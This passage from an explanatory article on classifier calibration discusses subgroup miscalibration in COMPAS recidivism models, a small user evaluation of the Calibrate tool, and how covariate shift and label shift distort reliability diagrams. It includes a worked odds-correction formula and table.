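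They tested the tool on COMPAS data, records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They trained three models without the defendants' ages. All three looked well calibrated overall, except at one model's highest and lowest scores. But all three gave scores that were too high for defendants aged 45 and over. Adding age as a feature brought the curves for this group closer to the diagonal with little change in accuracy.

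The same four practitioners evaluated Calibrate by trying it on a census dataset and commenting aloud. They liked it, especially how quickly they could create subgroups. One of them mistook the steps in the learned curve for real changes in calibration, and found a smooth spline curve much easier to read. This is weak evidence that the tool works, since the four had helped to design it and nobody measured whether they reached better conclusions. Xenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a quantitative user study. Quick exploration can also produce false alarms, because an analyst who checks 20 subgroups of a calibrated model at the 5% level should expect about one.

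### When the population changes

A reliability diagram describes only the population its cases came from. If a clinic uses the disease model from the earlier table and 80% of its patients are old, 26% of those with a predicted risk of 0.2 will have the disease. The model and the risk for each kind of patient are the same, but the errors no longer cancel. Statisticians call this change in the mix of cases covariate shift.

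Label shift is a change in the base rate while the cases within each class stay alike. For example, flu may become more common while its symptoms remain the same. Flores and colleagues give the formula for its effect on a calibrated score. In terms of odds, f/(1 − f), it is

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the old base rate and π the new one. Suppose a model is calibrated where half of the patients have a disease, and a hospital uses it where only 10% do. All the odds shrink by a factor of nine.

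| Score | Frequency at the old base rate | Frequency at the new base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A calibration curve that lies on the diagonal for one dataset can fall far below it when the class balance changes. Developers often cause this shift themselves by training medical models on data with more balanced classes than doctors will meet in practice. Xenopoulos and colleagues saw the effect when they resampled training data in which one class made up 90% of the cases. Models trained on the resampled data gave that class scores that were far too low and the rare classes scores that were far too high.

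If the new base rate is known, the formula also corrects the scores. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that this correction leaves the AUC unchanged. If the AUC in the new population differs from the original AUC by more than chance would explain, something besides the base rate must have changed.

Analysts therefore need to test the explanation before applying the correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a changed default rate as one of several possible reasons a credit model's calibration drifts over time. Its check uses the default rate observed in the later period, which a lender would not know when making the loans.

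When the new base rate is uncertain, Flores and colleagues suggest requiring calibration only over the range of scores that could affect the decision. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 20%, and the base rate at the new hospital is between 5% and 10%. By the formula, the 20% threshold corresponds to an original score between 0.69 and 0.83, so the original curve has to be close to the diagonal in that range. Errors elsewhere do not affect the decision as long as they leave patients on the correct side of the threshold.
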